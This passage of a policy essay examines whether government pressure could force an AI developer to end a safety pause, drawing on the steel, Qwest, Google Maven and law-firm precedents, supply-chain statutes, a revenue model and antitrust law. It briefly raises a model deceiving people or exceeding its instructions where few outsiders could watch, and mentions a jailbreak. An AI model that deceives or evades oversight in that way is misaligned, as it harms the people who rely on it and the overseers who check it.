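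No official forced these changes. Google wanted the business, its competitors were taking it, and managers had become less afraid of their staff. In 2024 the company fired about 50 employees after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. So a government that can wait several years may not need to punish a company for leaving.

### The law firms

Between February and April 2025, Trump issued orders against law firms that had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. The orders against four of the firms sought to keep their lawyers out of federal buildings and away from officials, suspend their security clearances, and make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*.

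The disclosure rule caused much of the harm to the firms because it affected their private clients. Hegseth's order against Anthropic later had a similar effect. Perkins Coie told a judge that its 15 largest clients brought in about a quarter of its revenue and that most of them had or wanted government contracts.

The orders set no terms for their removal. Paul Weiss, whose order came on March 14, reached a deal six days later. It promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the president supported and gave up its diversity policies, and Trump withdrew the order. Its chairman, Brad Karp, told staff that winning in court would not have solved the problem because clients would still have seen the firm as out of favor. He said the firm could not survive a long dispute and complained that other firms had been trying to poach its clients and lawyers.

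Eight more firms settled before Trump had issued any order against them. Together the nine promised $940 million of free work. The four firms below sued:

| Firm | Date of order | Days until a judge first blocked part of it | Days until a judge struck it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | March 6, 2025 | 6 | 57 |
| Jenner & Block | March 25, 2025 | 3 | 59 |
| WilmerHale | March 27, 2025 | 1 | 61 |
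| Susman Godfrey | April 9, 2025 | 6 | 79 |

Judges appointed by presidents of both parties held all four orders unconstitutional. Anthropic later waited more than four times as long for its first court order as any of these firms did.

The Justice Department appealed. In March 2026 it told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop the appeals, then decided to continue, and the court allowed it. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026) reported that the firms cited Paul Weiss's deal in their briefs. The deal helped them because the government's acceptance of $40 million in free legal work made it harder to argue that the firms it targeted were a danger to the country.

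The law firms' case is weakest on security clearances. Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* reports that at the argument on May 14, 2026, the government's lawyer said courts could not review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even over a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. One lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* thought this part of the orders was among the department's best chances of a partial win. AI developers that do classified work also depend on clearances, so a government victory on this point would let officials pressure them without court review.

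The settlements have so far cost the law firms less than they seemed to. Kirkland & Ellis promised $125 million of free work in April 2025. ABA Journal's *Kirkland provided $11.8M in free legal work for Trump administration* (2026) cites figures from congressional Democrats showing that the firm had provided at least $11.8 million, or about 9 percent, by November 2026, including $2.2 million for the Pentagon. Kirkland had also turned down some projects, such as the renaming of the Kennedy Center. Scripps News' *Trump unsuccessfully pressured law firms to work for free on his DC renovation projects* (2026) describes another failed request. After settling, the firms could still refuse some requests, but they had to keep doing so.

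Free work is also an incomplete measure of what the government gained. Law360's *How Nonprofits Are Adjusting To A New Pro Bono Landscape* reported that some large firms now avoid cases against the government, and that nonprofit groups have had to rely more on small firms and their own lawyers. But refusing to settle also brought in business. In April 2025 Microsoft moved a lawsuit from Simpson Thacher, which had settled with the government, to Jenner & Block, which was fighting it.

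### When companies yield

The cases differ on four conditions that might explain why some companies gave way:

| Case | Rivals ready to take the business | Dependence on government work | Unity among companies | Quick help from a court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, 1962 | Yes, at lower prices | Low | Collapsed in three days | None sought | Yielded |
| Qwest, 2001 | Yes | Low | Others reportedly cooperated | Little prospect, because of secrecy | Refused |
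| Google, 2018 | Yes | Very low | Competitors kept selling | Not needed | Left, returned later |
| Law firms that settled | Yes | High through clients | Poor | Available, not used | Yielded |
| Law firms that sued | Yes | High through clients | Poor | Within six days | Refused and won in the trial courts |

Every company had rivals, so their presence alone cannot explain which companies yielded. Whether a company yielded depended on what business its rivals could take. When Google left Maven, its competitors gained one contract, but Inland could take U.S. Steel's ordinary customers, and other law firms could take Paul Weiss's clients. A company that could lose its ordinary customers has days to decide, while one that could lose only government work has months.

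Direct government income was small in all these cases, and it predicts very little about which companies gave way. How much a company's customers depend on the government seems to matter more. The law firms are the best evidence, because they faced similar threats in the same weeks and could go to the same courts. Many of the firms that settled earned much of their money from mergers and other corporate deals, which often need a regulator's approval. The firms that sued did more of their business in court, where clients may value a lawyer who fights the government. The pattern is imperfect, because the firms that settled also had large courtroom practices.

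None of the groups stayed united. More than 500 law firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, but most of the largest firms did not, and signing did not oblige a firm to turn away a frightened client. The steelmakers could hardly even try to stay united, because competitors who agree to hold out together on price break antitrust law, and the grand jury was investigating whether they had done so.

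Court relief helped firms that had already decided to fight. Perkins Coie had won its first court order eight days before Paul Weiss settled, so Paul Weiss knew that a judge might act quickly. Karp, the Paul Weiss chairman, objected that clients would not feel safe even if a judge suspended the executive order against the firm. Qwest had a weaker case to bring, since it would have had to prove why it lost a contract while the request behind the dispute stayed classified.

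These cases are a biased sample, because disputes become famous when they end dramatically. People remember the steel fight because the companies backed down within three days, and Nacchio's claim drew attention because he was about to go to prison. A company makes no news if it changes its plans after one phone call from an official, or if it refuses and hears nothing more. Few people would know about the eight firms that settled in advance if Trump had not announced the deals himself.

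The steel industry's later price disputes had less clear outcomes. In April 1963, a year after the confrontation, Wheeling Steel raised selected prices by an average of $6 a ton. Time reported that the White House said nothing for 48 hours while officials tried to work out whether the rest of the industry would follow. Other companies then raised some of their prices, and Kennedy accepted the increases. When Bethlehem raised the price of structural steel by $5 a ton at the end of 1965, U.S. Steel's chairman, Roger Blough, flew to Washington and consulted the treasury and defense secretaries before acting, according to Time's *Steel*. They told him it was no time for price increases, but he still raised the price by $2.75.

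## Could this pressure end a safety pause?

A steelmaker could undo a price increase with one announcement. An AI developer that has stopped work on a model might need anything from a day to months to give officials what they want, depending on whether it has stopped training, internal use or release.

### What the government loses in each kind of pause

If a developer stops training, the government keeps the models it already has, though it needs the developer to keep hosting any that run in the cloud. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding a model's weights "commands the capability on its own terms", whatever the vendor's policies or finances.

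The government loses almost nothing in the first weeks of a training pause, but the loss grows as its existing models age. Grogan points out that a model's training data end at a cutoff date. Search tools can supply newer facts, but they do not make an old model much better at finding software flaws. An agency that was satisfied with its model in January still has that model in July, but by then rival developers may be selling a better one and a foreign government may be using one against the United States. The loss is largest if the paused developer was ahead of everyone else or if all the American developers have stopped.

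If a developer pauses internal use of its best model, the government loses nothing directly, but the developer builds its next model more slowly. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. Officials might not notice the slowdown for months. They would also have trouble checking whether a company had obeyed a demand to resume, because they cannot see which models its engineers use.

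A pause in release is the easiest kind for officials to attack, because the model already exists and they may want it, as they wanted Mythos in April. They can also propose, as a compromise, that the developer give the model only to the government. If the developer is worried about criminals using the model, supplying a few agencies may preserve most of the benefit of the pause. But if it is worried that the model itself will deceive people or exceed its instructions, a classified network is a poor place for it, because few outsiders could see it misbehave.

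Switching off a model that agencies already use goes further than any of these. The government immediately loses a working tool and so has a reason to fight the shutdown.

### Could a pause count as a supply-chain risk?

Officials who wanted to punish a pause might designate the company a supply-chain risk, as they did with Anthropic. No court has ruled on whether a pause can justify that designation. Any answer is an inference from the two 2026 decisions and could change if the D.C. Circuit rehears Anthropic's case.

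Section 3252 is a poor fit for an announced pause in training. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California limited the statute to covert attacks, and a company that announces a pause is acting openly. The statute also concerns tampering with national security systems, which a company does not do by stopping training.

Section 4713 is more of a threat because of how the D.C. Circuit's majority read two of its verbs. CCIA reported that the majority took "manipulate" to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". The majority considered what Anthropic does and treated the company's reasons as irrelevant, so a sincere fear of catastrophe would be no defense. Officials could argue that a developer controls the distribution and maintenance of its models, both of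 which the definition mentions, and that by holding back new versions, the developer declines to allow the military something it needs.

The argument that a pause creates a supply-chain risk has a gap, because someone has to manipulate a covered product, and an unfinished model is not yet a product. The old model still does everything it did when the government bought it. If declining to build a better version were manipulation, any software company that ended a product line would be a supply-chain risk. Exclusion would also be a strange remedy, since the agency head must find it necessary to reduce the risk, and refusing to buy from a company does nothing about a shortage of its products.

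Officials could try to bring a pause under the statute through a contract, since the D.C. Circuit based its ruling on Anthropic's refusal of "a contract term the Department deemed essential", as quoted by Reason. If the Pentagon asked a paused developer to promise a new model every six months and the developer refused, the dispute would resemble Anthropic's. Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that, under the majority's definition, a contractor that will enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating a product. The statute fits a refusal to build a product less well than a restriction on one, but a court that defers heavily to the Pentagon might accept the argument.

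At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Rao suggested that the government's lack of trust in a vendor could help justify excluding it, Bloomberg Government reported. An official could say that a company that decides for itself to stop training might next stop hosting a model that soldiers rely on.

| What the developer does openly | Section 3252 | Section 4713, as the D.C. Circuit reads it |
|---|---|---|
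| Stops training | Very unlikely to apply | Unlikely, unless it refuses a contract term requiring new models |
| Bars its own staff from using a model | Very unlikely to apply | Very unlikely to apply |
| Withholds a finished model from everyone | Very unlikely to apply | Arguable if the government has contracted for it, otherwise unlikely |
| Switches off a model the government uses | Unlikely to apply | Likely to apply |

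A company that publicly explains its pause may gain a free speech claim, but it would have trouble proving to the D.C. Circuit that its speech caused the punishment. If officials act when training stops and mention only the pause, they can say the company's explanation made no difference.

### How pressure could lead a company to resume

Someone at the company has to decide to resume a training run, so a designation alone would not restart it. Officials would have to change the managers' minds or help someone else replace them.

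Losing government revenue makes a pause more expensive for a large developer but not impossible, because agencies buy little from it directly. Losing customers who also work for the government costs far more. According to evidence before the California court, several law firms sent alerts after Hegseth's February order suggesting that defense contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. A paused developer's customers would have a second reason to leave, because its models would be falling behind. Its managers might not be able to tell which losses came from the government and which from the pause, and ending the pause would address only the losses it had caused.

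Losing computing power could make it impossible for the company to operate. But a developer without chips cannot train anything, so cutting off the supply is a poor way to end a training pause. Officials gain most by threatening to cut it off without doing so. Carrying out the threat would prolong the pause or ruin the company. Ruining the company might still end the pause if a buyer willing to continue training acquired the model's weights and hired the staff.

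Investors can bring the government into a company's affairs. The technology writer Mike Masnick reported that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government to the "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) that led to June's export restrictions. Amazon also supplies both Anthropic and the Pentagon. During a pause, a company in the same position could also tell officials that the developer was exaggerating the danger.

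Shareholders with enough votes can end a pause by electing new directors, who can then replace the chief executive. This would be hard at Anthropic, where the founders and a trust hold most of the control. At a company with ordinary shares, a falling share price might be enough to end a pause, and officials who wanted that could help by doing nothing to calm investors. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40 percent of the stock market had ties to AI. A long pause at a leading developer could therefore hurt people who own no AI shares directly, and they would complain to the president.

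Staff could sustain a pause or weaken it. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear reaction. People who believe this would resist an impatient official's pressure to restart a dangerous run.

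But the statement was a request for the government's help and did not commit anyone to refuse work. Employees who disagree with a pause can also join a rival that is still training, and those who own shares in their employer have more reason to leave if the share price drops. Managers might then resume training just to keep the team together. Losing researchers during a pause hurts the company, and if enough of them leave, it may be unable to resume later.

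The threat of compulsion puts the most pressure on a developer when the model is already finished, because an order to restart training would be on weaker legal ground. Managers who expect any order may still prefer to end a pause early, with safeguards they have chosen, before officials can dictate worse ones.

### Why officials can stop payments faster than a company can train

An official can stop a payment with an email, but training a model takes longer. Grogan describes a frontier training run as using millions of hours of processor time over weeks or months. People have to prepare the data, notice when the run is going wrong and decide what to change. Engineers who think the work is dangerous can do all this slowly or badly, which would be hard for an outsider to prove and harder for a judge to check than whether a company delivered a shipment.

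The company's losses therefore begin on the first day, but the government might not get a new model until months after the company gives in. Officials have to keep up the pressure until the company agrees to resume, and then trust it to do the work properly. If training stopped partway through, engineers can continue from the last saved copy, which shortens the wait.

This protection is getting weaker as AI takes over more of the work. A company that can leave most of a training run to its own models needs fewer willing employees, so a few managers could restart training over everyone else's objections. A company that pauses internal use of its models as well as training keeps more of the protection, because managers cannot then use the models to replace employees who refuse.

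### A six-month training pause

An example with invented assumptions shows which losses would matter. A lab with finances roughly like Anthropic's in late 2026 takes in $17 billion a quarter. It pauses all large training runs for six months (182 days) but keeps selling its existing models as before. Without government pressure, its sales would stay at that rate, totaling $34 billion over the pause.

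Direct federal contracts bring the lab $100 million a year, and defense-linked customers provide 10 percent of its revenue. One cloud company supplies 40 percent of its computing power. Before the pause, the lab used 60 percent of its total computing power to serve customers and 40 percent for training and research. The pause frees 25 of those 40 percentage points, and safety research uses the other 15.

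If the lab loses the cloud company, it keeps 60 percent of its computing capacity. Safety research uses 15 points of that, which leaves 45 for customers who need 60. The lab can then meet three-quarters of customer demand and loses a quarter of its revenue. The table assumes that each loss starts on the first day and continues at a steady rate.

| What the lab loses | Share of its revenue | Lost in 27 days | Lost in 182 days |
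|---|---|---|---|
| Direct federal contracts | 0.15% | $7 million | $50 million |
| Defense-linked customers | 10% | $0.5 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Its largest cloud supplier | 25% | $1.3 billion | $8.5 billion |

The third column shows what the lab would lose if it waited as long as Anthropic did for a first court order, and the last column shows what it would lose if it got no relief. The main ruling came 181 days after the ban in one of Anthropic's cases and 200 days after filing in the other. At that speed, the lab would get its main ruling around the last day of its pause, or more than two weeks after the pause ended.

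The lab could ignore the loss of its direct contracts. Losing its defense-linked customers would hurt, but a company with reserves as large as Anthropic's could absorb the loss for six months. It would also survive losing the cloud company, and would save some money by no longer paying for that company's machines. A worse problem than the cost is that its managers could keep every customer by shutting down the safety research, even though that research may be the reason they paused.

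The result depends on how much of the lab's computing power the supplier provides. If the cloud company had provided only 15 percent, the lab would have 85 percent left and need 75, so it would lose no sales for lack of computing power once it had moved its work. The pause would help, because idle training chips could serve customers. The move would take time, though, and models on the lost machines would be unavailable until the move was complete. The lab would also lose any customers who insisted on buying through that cloud company.

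The pause could cost the lab more than any of the government's measures. If its sales would otherwise have grown by 20 percent a quarter, the lab gives up about $10.9 billion by pausing for six months. Managers who have already accepted that loss are unlikely to change their minds because of a $3.4 billion loss from government action, though it might sway managers who were already close to resuming.

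A longer pause would be harder to afford. If its sales stayed flat, a lab with computing bills like Anthropic's would owe its suppliers more in a year than it earned. Reserves can cover the difference for a while, but lenders may withdraw credit from a company with no new product. A lab planning to stop for two years would have to renegotiate with its suppliers, which also answer to the government.

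### Would officials want the pause to end?

Officials might not press a company to end a safety pause if it could show them the danger. The administration itself delayed new models in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted the government to have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. An administration with that power might welcome a developer that paused voluntarily.

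A company can show officials its model breaking into a copy of a bank's network. It would have more trouble convincing them that a model that is honest in almost every test and deceptive in a few is dangerous, because they would have to trust the company's interpretation of the results. Axios expected Amodei's proposals to bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing, and a pause would attract the same suspicion.

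Officials could also believe the evidence and want the model more because of it, since a model that can break into a bank can also break into an enemy's command system. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

Even a sympathetic government may act slowly. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. A department that wants to punish a company can act in an afternoon, before the officials who might protect the company have had a briefing.

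### Paying a rival instead

A simpler option for officials is to leave the paused company alone and buy from a competitor. The pause would then continue but achieve less. The company would still avoid building a model it considers dangerous, and its safety research may help others. But if it also hoped to delay such models everywhere, the government would defeat that purpose by paying a competitor to build them.

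Axios described the slowdown as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly although both would gain by cooperating. Suppose two labs each score 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue. If only one continues, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each lab gains a point by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and score 1. If a government contract is worth another point to any lab that continues, the gain from continuing rises to 2. The penalty for continuing would then have to exceed 2 points, instead of 1, to make both labs pause.

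The scores assume that continuing is worse for everyone but not disastrous. A lab that expected its next model to cause a disaster would score that result far below zero and stop even if the others continued, as Amodei has said Anthropic would. The dilemma applies to labs that are worried but unsure, which are also the labs that a government contract influences most.

The government could also rely on models whose weights anyone can download. Grogan expects governments to favor these because no vendor can take them back, but notes that the leading open reasoning models in early 2026 came mostly from Chinese institutions. The Pentagon would hardly want to depend on those institutions, so a competing American developer is the likelier replacement for now.

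### Joint pauses and antitrust law

If all the leading developers paused together, the government would have no American rival to give their contracts to. After Amodei called for common limits in September, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Roger Cheng, 2026) reported that competing labs rarely agree on something so critical, but that other forces were still pushing them to go faster.

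Antitrust law is one obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal among competitors to produce less is a standard example. Good intentions are a poor defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to ban competitive bidding to prevent unsafe work.

Developers could reply that they were setting a safety standard, which courts treat more leniently than a limit on output. This reply would be more plausible if the agreement only barred training models beyond a certain level of tested danger without certain safeguards. A ban on all training until June looks like a limit on output.

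Each developer can lawfully pause on its own, even if the others then do the same. It takes a larger risk if it announces that it will pause once its competitors agree to, since a prosecutor could treat the announcement as an invitation to make a deal.

The government can remove most of this antitrust risk. The Justice Department can tell companies beforehand that it does not plan to sue, though customers still could. Congress can also pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act offers an antitrust defense to companies that join a voluntary agreement the president has approved for national defense. That part of the act is permanent, so it would survive if Congress let the rest expire. All these solutions depend on the government's cooperation.

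### Arguments about gradual government control

Two years before most of these events, Cheng and Katzke (2024) predicted in *Soft Nationalization* that the US government would take control of AI developers step by step as its security concerns grew. They expected the government to combine several policy tools and take full ownership only as a last resort. They considered a new Manhattan Project an unrealistic model, partly because the industry already had more than $1 trillion in private funding.

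Events in 2026 mostly fit the prediction. Officials used contracts, a designation, export restrictions and approval of customers, but did not take over any company. All these tools affect what a developer sells or who can buy it. They give officials several ways to stop a release or punish a pause, but no direct way to make a company train a model. Gradual control could therefore leave the government better able to impose a pause than to end one.

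The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that whether a government decides a leading developer is too important to stay in private hands depends on how it perceives the risks and on possible leaps in AI. A pause could bring both to officials' attention. If a company stopped because its next model was far more capable than anything before it, the government would learn from the pause that the company had such a model.

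The democratic argument for letting officials press such a company is that, if the country's defense depends on AI, voters have a better claim than the company's directors to decide whether to risk falling behind. Grogan describes the government as reasserting "its historic role as gatekeeper of strategic technology". The argument is strongest when the military already relies on a model and the developer wants to withdraw it. It is weaker when the developer only declines to build another one, because the public loses nothing it already has and elected officials can pay somebody else to do the work.

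The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, makes the opposing case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. It rejects both government ownership and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. It argues that both assume AI is too important to leave to competition and decentralized experiments. On this view, officials should not push a paused developer to resume, but they also should not help it hold back its competitors, which would be free to overtake it.

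### What would help a pause hold

A developer can prepare for a pause before it needs one. In its government contracts, it can refuse to promise new models and reserve the right to stop training or withhold a release for safety reasons. It can also offer to help a customer move to another supplier. Lin cited such an offer from Amodei when she rejected the idea that Anthropic had used the private negotiations to strong-arm the military.

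Agencies will object less to a pause if their current models keep running. Giving them their own copies is the surest way to ensure this, but the developer then cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. If the developer hosts the model, it can still withdraw it, which gives officials a reason to worry about losing access. A developer could reasonably deliver copies of older models that it understands well and host only its newest ones.

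Officials are also more likely to accept a pause if they know what would end it. A company could publish which test results would make it stop and which safeguards would let it resume, then have outside evaluators report to the government as well as to its board. Briefing the agencies before the public announcement would also help, because a defense secretary who learns about a pause from the news may assume that the company is trying to embarrass him.

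Computing contracts deserve as much attention as government contracts. If a cloud supplier must give 90 days' notice before cutting the developer off, the developer has time to seek a court order and move its work to another supplier. Using several suppliers also helps, as the six-month example suggests, and so does holding cash that lenders cannot withdraw.

Congress could give companies protections they cannot arrange themselves. It could amend Section 4713 to say that declining to develop or sell a product is not manipulation, and to require notice before any exclusion unless an attack is under way. It could also exempt joint safety limits from antitrust law if outside inspectors checked them. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the government to help build tools for a slowdown. A reliable way to confirm that competitors had stopped training would be among the most useful.

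These measures protect a finished model least. A few engineers can install it on a government server, and after that officials need no further cooperation from the people who built it. A developer worried about its next model can resist government pressure longer if it stops before finishing training.
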